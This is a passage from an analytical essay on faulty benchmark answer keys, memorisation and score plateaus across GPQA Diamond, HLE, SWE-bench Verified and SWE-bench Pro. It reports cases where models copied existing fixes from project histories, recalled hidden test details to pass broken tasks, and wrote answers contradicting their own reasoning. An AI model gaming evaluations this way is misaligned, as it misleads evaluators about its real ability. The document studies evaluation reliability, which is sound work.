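Their method uses an item response model, which assumes that a stronger system has a better chance on every question, so systems that do well on the whole test should also do well on any one question. Suppose five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. On one question, the top three are right and the other two are wrong. The correlation between being right on this question and the overall score, called the *item-total correlation*, is +0.87. On another question, the top two are wrong and the other three are right, and the correlation is −0.87. The second question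 is worth checking, because a wrong key would explain why the better models lose the point.

Truong and colleagues prove that under this model the item-total correlation is always positive. A system's chance of success on any item rises with its ability, and two quantities that both rise with ability can't be negatively correlated across systems. For the same reason, success on one item should never be negatively correlated with success on another. They therefore use two more signals: the average correlation between an item and each of the others, and a score that compares these correlations with what chance would produce.

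Researchers applied the method to nine tests, using published answers from many models. Experts then read the flagged questions and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them, the method's precision on its best test. On the GSM8K word problems, other researchers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so about 9% of questions picked at random would have a fault. The computation takes about a minute for a thousand questions.

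Precision doesn't show how many faults the method misses. On GSM8K, the method found many invalid questions early in the list, but the rate at which it found them then dropped quickly, and no single signal found them all.

A test that mixes subjects can break the assumption that all its questions measure a single ability. If a test is mostly biology and a few models are unusually good at physics, a sound physics question may correlate negatively with the total score. Truong and colleagues show that this can happen when questions draw on different skills. An expert has to separate these false alarms from faulty questions.

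The other kind is a question that every model fails. Its scores are all zero, so there is no correlation to calculate, and a wrong key looks the same as a very hard question. Filtering questions against models keeps the ones they all fail, so the method is least useful on a new test like HLE. It becomes more useful as models improve and their results begin to differ, because the strongest models will solve the hard questions and keep failing the ones with wrong keys.

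## Scores above the ceiling: predicting the author's answer instead of the true one

If an item's answer key is wrong, a system earns the point only by giving the author's wrong answer. Blind guessing among four options does this 25% of the time, but it almost never does on exact-match items, where the system has to produce a number or an expression itself. A system that always gives the true answer scores zero on items with wrong keys, which is worse than guessing, so a score above chance on these items needs an explanation.

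In his NYU post, Rein proposes using expert agreement as a test's ceiling, with the caveat that a model can learn to predict the author's mistakes. Some mistakes are predictable because the author relied on a common misconception or made an obvious typing error. Rein expects gains above the ceiling to come largely from predicting such mistakes. To score above it, a model has to match mistakes that the validators didn't share, because his estimate already counts an item as sound if a validator repeated the author's error.

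His example is the misworded question about Kraus operators. Experts could still answer it as its author intended, and a good enough model could too. The noise it describes is a weighted sum of four terms whose weights must add up to 1, so a solver can rule out the options that fail this check without using the misprinted operator.

Rein considers modelling other people's mistakes a useful skill, so he would still find scores above the ceiling informative. That seems fair for the Kraus question, but less so for the titration in which the chemist recorded 25 millilitres instead of 10, since a system that answers 25 gives the user a wrong volume.

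### How matching reverses a ranking

Suppose again that 18% of a test's items are defective, a realistic share for HLE. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely reviewed 99 of HLE's physics questions and found that the answer key was wrong or unphysical for 16 of them. The study chose the questions by type, without regard to whether a model had failed them.

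System A answers 95% of the sound items correctly and matches the key on 2% of the defective ones. System B answers only 90% of the sound items correctly but matches 40% of the defective keys. On a test of 100 items, the formula for the expected score gives:

| System | Points from 82 sound items | Points from 18 defective items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.9 | 0.4 | 78.3% |
| B | 73.8 | 7.2 | 81.0% |

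B leads by almost three points although A knows more. If B, like A, answered 95% of the sound items correctly, it would score 85.1%, above the 82% that a system with perfect knowledge and no matches would get.

B overtakes A only if its advantage in matching exceeds A's advantage in accuracy multiplied by (1 − e)/e, where e is the share of defective items. The table gives the matching advantage B needs, in percentage points.

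| Defective items | A leads by 1 point on sound items | A leads by 5 points | A leads by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 95 | impossible |
| 18% | 4.6 | 23 | 46 |
| 26% | 2.8 | 14 | 28 |

On a test with few defective items, matching the author's answers to those items can only reorder systems whose scores are already close, as the best systems' scores are on a saturated test. On GPQA Diamond, with 5% of items defective, a system that matches the author's answer on those items 19 percentage points more often than another gains about two questions.

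### Three ways to match a wrong answer

A system may give the author's answer instead of the true one because it saw the item with its key during training, because it shares a misconception with the author, or because it works out what the author meant to ask despite faulty wording. The score is the same in each case, but an evaluator can separate the causes by changing the item and asking again.

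Suppose the chemist's error in the titration was to use the wrong ratio between the two substances. If the evaluator doubles the amount of the substance in the flask, the correct answer rises from 10 to 20 millilitres. A system that memorised the key will still tend to answer 25, while one that makes the chemist's mistake will answer 50.

When an item omits an assumption, the evaluator can add one that the author did not have in mind. CritPt's Kitaev question did not specify which of two energy formulas to use. If the question is changed to specify the less usual formula, a system that had guessed the usual one will give a quarter of its earlier energy, while a system that memorised the answer may repeat the old number.

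Only the third way of matching, reading a badly worded question as its author intended, is a skill that the test's users would want to reward. Experts do this in their ordinary work, and a system that does it would still get the point if someone fixed the wording. A system would lose the points it earned in the other two ways as soon as someone corrected the key.

Researchers usually look for memorisation less directly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hid one of the wrong options in MMLU questions and asked six models to reconstruct it. Across the study's checks of this kind, an average of 72.5% of the questions were flagged as memorised, against a 5% baseline for random guessing. This probably overstates how much the models had memorised. A model that knows the subject can often guess roughly what a missing wrong option looks like, so a random baseline is too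 low. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial reconstructions, 76.6%, but scored zero on a stricter test of exact recall.

*Too Big to Fool* (2024) tested a control model, DCLM-7B, that was guaranteed never to have seen MMLU, gradually removing the question until only the answer options were left. The model still scored above chance, and its accuracy fell in much the same way as that of a model deliberately trained on the test. Some options are obviously false, and others reveal what the question must have been. Scoring above chance without the question therefore doesn't prove that a model has seen the test.

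Gema and colleagues found that in most of MMLU's error-prone subjects, models did worse on faulty questions than on sound ones, but in professional law and formal logic they did about as well or better. The researchers suggested that the models had memorised the answers, since they should not otherwise be able to match the key on faulty questions. But MMLU's law questions assume American law without stating it, and a model that makes the same assumption can match the key without having memorised it. The samples were also small. Experts found faults in somewhat more than 10 of the 100 questions they checked in each subject, so one answer could change a model's accuracy on the faulty questions by several percentage points.

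Exact-match questions with wrong answer keys offer better evidence, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong number by chance. The key for HLE's question about four stars gives −√2, an impossible value, when the correct answer is 2 − √2. A model that answers −√2 has either made the same mistake as the author or seen the key, and its working should show which.

Training can also make a model give an answer that contradicts its own working. Claudius Papirus's *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about Anthropic's report on that model, describes a maths problem for which the training data held a wrong answer. The model worked out 24 but wrote 48, then did the same again. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" in its report. The video is a second-hand source and describes a training problem, not a benchmark item, but the case illustrates a warning from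 Ansari and colleagues that developers who optimise for scores on flawed tests risk reinforcing wrong answers and penalising correct reasoning.

### Matching rates on HLE

On HLE, models seldom match a defective answer key. Zhai and colleagues changed 26% of the items, and the model that most often matched the original answers to those items, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 20% of the time. Those matches add about five points to its score.

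On the changed items, GPT-5.2 was third before the repairs, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and first after them, with 52.5%. On the whole test, the top three stayed in the same order, with Gemini 3 Pro first, Claude Opus 4.6 second and GPT-5.2 third.

Stronger models generally matched the original keys more often than weaker ones such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which matched about 8%. If the keys were simply wrong, better models should match them less often, because they would find the true answer more often. The pattern is probably partly due to changed items that had a correct key but a badly worded question, where a strong model could work out the intended meaning. Some models may also have seen the answers in training, since HLE had been public for about a year when the team tested them.

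The HLE-Physics audit gives another estimate, if each model did equally well on the retained questions before and after it.

| Model | Estimated matching rate on the dropped questions |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5% |

Ansari and colleagues gave Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash web search, so the models could have found a published copy of the answer key, but the low match rates suggest that they rarely did. All the figures are probably lower than the rates for defective questions in general, because the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. On CMT-Benchmark, where the reviewers checked every question and many defects were missing assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the key on at least 35% of the defective questions.

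### SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks provide the best-documented scores above a ceiling. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it. The answer key, which the model does not see, is a set of automatic tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and others check that nothing else has broken. The project's own developers wrote most of the tests, each to check one particular fix.

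In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to clean up SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the original fix that the description didn't mention. In 26, they checked for extra features, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

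One problem asks the model to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers happened to write as part of their fix. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails at the import, before the tests check whether its solution works. In another problem, the developers fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

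If those 82 problems were the only defective ones and no model could pass them, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was just below it, which is consistent with scores levelling off because few passable problems remained. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework concerned, had added this parameter around version 4.1, and wrote that hidden tests would check for it.

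In this case, the model remembered facts about the project and then worked out what the answer key must contain. Other cases were plain recall. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a fix word for word. GPT-5 could see the original fixes and might have leaked them to the models, so OpenAI checked for leaks with another model and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

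OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the scores. It also found some evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. The original developers' code is on the public web, so a model can learn the reference solutions without being trained on SWE-bench itself.

### A score ten points over

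Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from the 80.8% Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. One commenter in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum thread about the release, had thought the test saturated well below 100% and had not been sure 93.9% was possible.

Mythos Preview's score means it missed about 30 of the 500 problems. Even if all 30 were among the 82 that OpenAI called broken, it passed the other 52, or at least 63% of the broken problems. A model that simply wrote correct code could not have done this unless OpenAI's engineers had greatly overestimated how restrictive the tests were.

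Anthropic tested whether memorisation explained the gain. According to *SWE-bench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report, a Claude model estimated how likely each solution was to come from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted any resemblance that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged for any model from all the models' scores. *Section 6*, a summary from the same site, reports that the gains remained at every threshold, strict or lenient.

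This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against the kind of recall in the `edit_only` case. There, a model needs to remember only one name and can write the rest itself, so its code may not look copied. Mythos Preview may also be better at guessing what a project's developers would have called things, which is a real skill, though 52 such guesses seem like a lot. A fairer test would use problems that developers fixed after the model's training ended. Recall can't help with those, so any remaining matches would have to come from inference.

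### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

OpenAI counts four kinds of fault as breakage, and one of them makes a task easier, so not every broken task is impossible to pass. If they all were, the ceiling would be about 70%, and a score of 80.3% would need a matching rate of at least 34%.

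| Fault | What happens to a correct solution | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests reject it unless it shares unstated details with the original fix | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests reject it for lacking something the prompt left out | Lowers them |
| Misleading prompt | The tests reject it for doing what the prompt asked | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests accept it, but also accept some incomplete solutions | Raises them |

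Hyrax (2026), a company blog, gives an example of the third kind. A prompt about rendering tables showed one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests required two.

A perfect programmer would pass the low-coverage tasks, so they shouldn't lower the ceiling. When OpenAI checked the tasks, its AI agents, working with a researcher, classed 4.1% of the test as low-coverage, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, classed 9.4% that way. The table removes these tasks from each group's count.

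| Who counted | All broken tasks | Without low-coverage tasks | Ceiling with no matches | Matching rate needed for 80.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 15% |
| Software engineers | 34.1% | 24.7% | 75.3% | 20% |

The top score of 80.3% is therefore only four or five points over the ceiling, and a model could pass 15% to 20% of the remaining broken tasks by following the project's naming habits. The true ceiling might also be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* was posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's first announcement. In a later reply, a reader who had checked the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable without reading the developers' minds or having memorised their code. That would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%, so the top score may not exceed it.

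The post's author had checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help and described lenient tests as the most common fault. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied one. SWE-bench Pro also adds a list of requirements to each task to warn solvers about details that the tests check. The author found that these lists often included much more than solvers needed to pass the tests, which gives away part of the solution. These faults inflate scores, and an audit that starts from a model's failures tends to miss them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started that way, and none of its named categories is for lenient tests.

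The post also describes a task that only a wrong answer can pass. A program called flipt had an operator meant to check that a value is not in a list, but a bug made it check that the value is in the list. The developers later fixed the bug, but SWE-bench Pro took its tests from the earlier version. For the value 3 and a list without a 3 in it, the correct answer is "true", but the test requires "false", so a model passes only if it reproduces the bug.

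Some models passed broken tasks by looking up the existing fix rather than remembering or inferring it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax cites a study by Cursor, a code editor company, which found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. A copied fix passes even the overly strict tests, because the developers wrote the tests to fit it.

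## Telling a limit of the test from a limit of the model

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed before OpenAI looked into why, and its engineers found faults in the tests that could explain much of the slowdown. Few benchmarks get such a close look. When the best scores stop rising, it is easier to conclude that the models have stopped improving, and for tests written by experts the argument usually goes like this:

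1. The best scores stop rising near the level of human experts.
2. The test would have registered further gains if the models had made any.
3. So the models stopped improving near the level of human experts.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. On GPQA Diamond, no reading of "the level of human experts" makes both of them true.

### The plateau on GPQA Diamond

Scores on GPQA Diamond have plateaued. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, still had the top score on Vals AI's list on 1 September, at 95.45%, although the list had added newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's measurements, which LLM Reference collects, are still rising slowly. Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash scored 94.1%, 94.8% and 95.4% within a month, and Gemini 4 Argon reached 96.4% in October. The rise from 94.1% to 96.4% amounts to between four and five questions.

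This plateau is well above the expert baseline. The experts OpenAI recruited scored just under 70%, while Vals AI measured o1 at 73%, o3 at 84% and Gemini 3 Pro at 92%. If human expertise held the models back, their scores should have stalled around 70%.

A defender of the argument could define "expert level" as the level of the people who wrote the questions. They agree with the key on every item by definition, so a plateau in the mid-90s is close to their level. But the test then can't register performance above that level, because no score is higher than full agreement with the key.

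Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview misses about nine of Diamond's 198 questions, and a better model could gain only on those of the nine that have correct answer keys. Diamond also compresses the differences between systems, as a comparison of two models shows. Ansari and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, without tools on their corrected physics tests, and Vals AI ran both on Diamond.

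In the item response model, if all items are equally hard, a system's ability minus the items' difficulty is ln(S/(1 − S)), where S is its score. Subtracting one system's value from another's gives the gap in ability.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-27B | Gap in points | Gap in ability units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5% | 88.9% | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| CMT-Benchmark, corrected | 78.1% | 54.6% | 23.5 | 1.1 |
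| HLE-Physics, corrected | 64.9% | 38.8% | 26.1 | 1.1 |
| CritPt, corrected | 54.6% | 28.2% | 26.4 | 1.1 |

The gap in ability is about one unit on all four tests, but on Diamond it looks only a quarter as large as on the others. The close match is partly luck, since the items are not equally hard and Diamond also covers biology and chemistry. Still, it suggests that a model one unit better than Gemini 3.1 Pro would score 22 points higher on CritPt, at about 77%, but less than three points higher on Diamond, even if every answer key were right.

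So the second premise is false for Diamond. We can't tell from Diamond whether models kept improving while their scores on it were flat, and the evidence has to come from tests with more room for scores to rise.

The plateau argument could work on a different kind of test. In its newsletter, Epoch AI describes an informal trial in which staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI systems in which step of the instructions each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. Anyone can check the answers against the booklet, and people seem to manage the task in well under half an hour, so both ceilings are probably far above 40%. If the best score stayed there for a year, we could fairly conclude that the models had stopped improving at this task.

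### The opposite argument

Even when a test caused a plateau, it doesn't follow that the models have surpassed the experts in ways the test can't measure, though people may jump to that conclusion.

Suppose a test has 100 items, and 18 of them have wrong answer keys. One system answers every item correctly. Another answers the 82 sound items correctly and gets the other 18 wrong, but with different wrong answers from the authors'. Both score 82 every time the test is run, even though the first system is right on the 18 items the authors got wrong and the second is no better than the authors.

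The difficulty ceiling leaves the same uncertainty. A system that solves every item has caught up with the authors on those questions, but it could be slightly or far ahead of them.

A faulty test can also hold scores down at any level. Before the physics audit, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all scored between 7% and 13% on PRISM-Physics, mostly because of grader errors. After the correction they scored between 85% and 95%. The test caused the low plateau, but this does not show that the models had surpassed the physicists who set the exercises.

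There is good evidence that models outscore experts on Diamond. It comes from the comparison with OpenAI's recruits and would be just as strong if the scores had never levelled off. But it covers only short questions with one checkable answer. Ansari and colleagues gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none. No physicist has solved them either, so this doesn't show that the models are worse than experts, but it does show that a score of 90% on closed questions is weak evidence of how well a model can do research.

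Models with excellent scores also make simple mistakes. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one of the school word problems in GSM8K. The newsletter's author admits that it is something of a trick question and that people get it wrong too.

### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers need a way to describe a plateau without first deciding what caused it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and the best score is near the highest the benchmark allows. If the top scores are that close but well below the maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. Better models could still get distinguishable scores on a stagnated benchmark.

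They measure how close the top scores are with an index between 0 and 1. It compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, with the gap's standard error:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n)

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

If the gap is much smaller than the noise, the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call an index high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

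In these formulas, n is an "effective" number of items. By default, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the actual number of items, so that the size of a test doesn't influence the index too strongly. For Diamond's 198 items, this gives about 14.

The top five scores on Vals AI's list are 95.45%, 95.20%, 94.70%, 94.44% and 93.94%, so the gap between first and fifth is about 1.5 points. Vals AI asks each model every question with two forms of prompt, and its scores are consistent with an average over the resulting 396 answers. The first model got 378 of them right and the fifth got 372.

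| Items counted | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its standard error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (the square root of 198) | 8.4 points | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 198 | 2.3 points | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The same scores give a very high index by the default method, which uses the square root of the number of items, and only a moderate one when every item counts. With 14 effective items, the fifth model could trail the first by almost six points, or about 12 questions, and the index would still be high. With all 198, a gap of 1.4 points is enough to bring it below 0.7. The square root is a convention and doesn't come from a measurement of Diamond's noise, so an index of 0.97 partly reflects how much noise the formula assumes.

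The index also depends on the list of scores. LLM Reference reports Epoch AI's five best scores as ranging from 95.4% to 96.4%. With all 198 items counted, these scores give a high index of about 0.78, while Vals AI's list gives a moderate 0.64.

The list gives only totals, so it can't establish that its first model is better than its fifth. The gap of 1.5 points is far below 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, with either count. But the standard error formula treats the models as if each had answered different questions, which overstates the noise. The fairest comparison looks only at answers that one model got right and the other got wrong. In the case most favourable to the leader, there are six such answers, on six different questions, and the leader is right on all of them. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the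 time, so the lead would just count as significant. If the fifth model was right on even one answer that the leader missed, the split would be seven to one. The chance of a split at least that lopsided would be about 7%, which is too high to count as significant.

The index can't show whether a benchmark is saturated or merely stagnated, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A hard test on which the first and fifth models scored 50% and 48.5% would have an index of 0.99, higher than Diamond's, even though better models might still answer the other half of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that good estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rarely available.

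In July 2026, SciCode's best scores were close together and at least 40 points below the maximum, so progress seemed to have stalled until Hu and colleagues corrected its automatic tests. The models had been much closer to the highest score achievable on the original test than its scale suggested.

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 benchmarks and found it high or very high for 29. Larger tests had lower values, but the formula alone makes this likely. On a test with 14,042 questions, the size of MMLU, Vals AI's five scores would have an index of 0.76 by the default method instead of 0.97. Their comparison of private and public tests is more informative. If models had reached top scores mainly by memorising published answers, tests with private questions should have a lower index, but theirs was about the same as that of public tests. Only eight of the 60 were private, so the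 comparison could have missed a modest benefit from secrecy.

### When strong models agree against the key

To find out whether a plateau reflects a limit of the test or of the model, someone has to look at the answers marked wrong. The best models have few of these on Diamond, and it is useful to know whether they gave the same answer on those questions or different ones.

If a model guesses at random among the three options marked wrong, seven guesses will all match about once in 729 tries. So when seven answers agree with each other but not with the key, blind guessing is very unlikely to be the reason. The key could be wrong, or the models could share a mistake, and models that learned from much the same text are likely to share mistakes.

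*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) flagged two Diamond questions, items 17 and 106, because all seven runs agreed on an option other than the keyed answer. The researchers also checked items 17, 89 and 126 by hand and found independent support for a wrong key only on item 17. Item 89 was ambiguous, and item 126 listed one of its wrong options twice, which doesn't stop a solver who knows the answer. They warn that a count of flagged questions is not an error rate.

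*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranked 19,164 questions from several tests by how suspicious the answer key looked, based on which models gave which answers. It flagged 874 of them, including six of the 165 Diamond questions. A random ranking would have flagged seven or eight Diamond questions on average.

On those six questions, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones settled on a plausible option marked wrong. A wrong answer key would produce this pattern, but so could GPQA's wrong options, which were written to tempt people without expert knowledge. A strong model may know enough to see why the tempting option is attractive but not enough to see why it fails. The researchers lacked the expertise to decide between these explanations, so they didn't try.

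When a model's answer differs from the key, an expert can judge which is wrong by reworking the question and checking the model's reasoning. If every step of the model's derivation holds up, the key is probably wrong. If the derivation relies on a rule that doesn't apply, the author probably designed the question to catch that mistake.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a far more pessimistic audit by an independent researcher, puts Diamond's defective share at 26% or more. It was not peer reviewed, and its summary gives the error rate for HLE as at least 47% in one place and 58% in another. The Diamond figure is hard to reconcile with the scores. To get 95.45% on a test with 26% defective items, a model would have to match the faulty keys on more than 80% of those items, but no model that Zhai and colleagues tested on HLE matched more than 20%. The figure could be right if it counts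 flaws that solvers can work around, such as misprints, but those barely lower the highest achievable score.

### Running the test again

A single run can make a model look worse than it is. If a model solves a certain question 30% of the time, it will fail all four of four attempts about once in four. With 16 attempts, the chance that it never solves the question is about one in 300. Repeated runs also help explain answers that don't match the key. If the model gives the same number every time, either it has learned something false or the key is wrong, but if the number keeps changing, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer.

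The runs need the same conditions, because the setup can affect the score more than the model does. Epoch AI measured Kimi K3 at 84.9% on Diamond with low reasoning effort, which limits how long the model works on each question, and at 93.1% with maximum effort.

*The Metanym Game* (2026), a paper proposing a test without an answer key, ran Diamond for comparison and reported a score of 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vals AI's score for the preview version of the model is almost 15 points higher, a difference of 29 questions. The paper counted void responses as wrong, which may explain some of the gap. When the paper also required an explicit final answer, the score dropped to 77.3%.

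These differences are several times the spread of Vals AI's top 15. If one laboratory tests last year's model at maximum effort and another tests this year's with a tighter limit, the scores could show a plateau or a decline even though the newer model is clearly better.

### Cleaning the key and testing again

The most direct check is to correct the answer key and run the models again. Scores should jump if the key was the problem, but if they barely move, most of the remaining failures are model errors.

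Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this for 15 older tests. The MIT group had noticed that models' scores on a benchmark tend to start below 50%, climb, and level off at around 90% to 95%. Researchers then declare the test saturated, attribute the remaining errors to faults in the answer key, and move on to a harder test, so any real mistakes by the models go unnoticed.

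They gave questions from each test to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. They call the cleaned tests "platinum" benchmarks, meaning tests on which a score of 100% is possible. The table gives the average number of errors per model, before and after the cleaning, for six of the tests.

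| Test | Questions before cleaning | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (school word problems) | 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |
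| Navigate (following directions) | 200 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0% |

Before the cleaning, the average model scored about 94% on SVAMP and 92% on MMLU's high school mathematics. SVAMP mostly had little left to measure, as its score suggested, since three quarters of the errors disappeared with the cleaning. But almost all the errors on the mathematics questions were real, and the cleaned test still separated the models very well. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, missed one question of 268, while the largest Llama 3.1 missed 28.

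Some of the remaining errors were on very easy questions. In one, somebody without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models said "it" was the pen, not the coffee. When a question asked for the later of two events, several models gave the earlier one more than 85% of the time.

Vendrow and colleagues checked every remaining error by hand, so these failures are real. Their count of bad questions is a minimum, because nobody inspected the questions on which every model matched the answer key. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have probably stopped making many of these mistakes.

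Models can also score above the key ceiling on such tests. In GSM8K, 27 of the 300 questions (9%) were badly written or had wrong keys, yet leading models were already scoring about 95%. Even if they answered every sound question correctly, they must have matched the key on at least about 12 of the 27 faulty ones.

The study shows that a score in the mid-90s is compatible with either explanation, so finding the cause of Diamond's plateau requires examining Diamond's own questions. Cleaning Diamond would cost much more, because each disputed question needs a specialist, while any careful reader can check a question about cookies. If experts focused on the questions that the top five models miss, they might have only a few dozen to rework. They would also need to check a sample of the questions that the models get right.

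### What physicists found in the remaining failures

The physics audit shows what failures remain after experts correct an answer key. Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol four times on each of the 462 questions left in their six corrected tests. On 45 of them, it gave fewer than two accepted answers. The published pass@4 scores can be used to separate the questions it never solved from those it solved once.

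| Test | Questions | Never solved | Solved once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 116 | 10 | 9 |
| PHYBench | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| UGPhysics | 82 | 5 | 1 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 3 | 0 |
| CritPt | 54 | 3 | 3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 462 | 26 | 19 |

The model can probably solve the 19 questions in the last column, but not reliably. Ansari and colleagues therefore treat mean@4 as the better guide to what a user would get from a single attempt. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91% of the questions at least once but averaged 79%.

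Even some of the 26 questions in the "never solved" column may be within the model's ability. The reviewers audited an earlier run and didn't attribute any failure on PRISM-Physics to GPT-5.6 Sol. For each retained question, it had either earned credit at least once or given an answer that they judged correct. In the later run, it missed three of those questions on all four attempts. It may have been unlucky, or the new grader may have rejected correct answers.

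Ansari and colleagues found several recurring mistakes among the 45 questions. Sometimes the model did the physics correctly and then answered a different question. One HLE item asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of diagrams that physicists use to calculate the energy of empty space. A symmetry factor is a whole number that counts the ways a diagram's parts can be rearranged without changing it. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals and answered 35/384 instead of 192. The mistake is understandable because physicists weight each diagram by the reciprocal of its factor in an actual calculation.

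In other cases the model overlooked a possibility that the question allowed. A CMT-Benchmark item describes electrons that can hop between the sites of a material and includes the claim that the material is superconducting. The question allows the hopping strength to be zero, in which case the electrons can't move from site to site, so no superconducting current can flow. The model accepted the claim every time.

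GPT-5.6 Sol also applied correct principles where they don't hold. One item is about a projectile that explodes in flight. Without air resistance, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path, so if they all land at the same moment, their centre of mass is where the whole projectile would have landed. The model used this rule in all four attempts. But the fragments in the question can land at different times, and the rule no longer applies once the ground pushes on one of them. In another item, the model took a minus sign in three of the four attempts from a paper that correctly calculates a related but different quantity.

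## Tests whose authors do not know the answer

The physicists who corrected the six tests had to work out the answers themselves, so their answer keys could be reliable only up to their own level. But checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, so an author can set a problem he or she can't solve.

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which the products of the matching entries in any two rows add up to zero. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) make a small one, since 1 − 1 = 0. Until 2026 nobody had found one with 668 rows. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications, or about a second on an ordinary computer. Searching by trying every possible grid might mean going through 2^446,224 of them.

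A test author who can write a program to check answers doesn't need to know the correct answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) starts from this observation and traces it to work by Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin in the early 1970s. An experiment, a later event or the rules of a game can also settle a question its author couldn't answer.

### Open problems that a program can check

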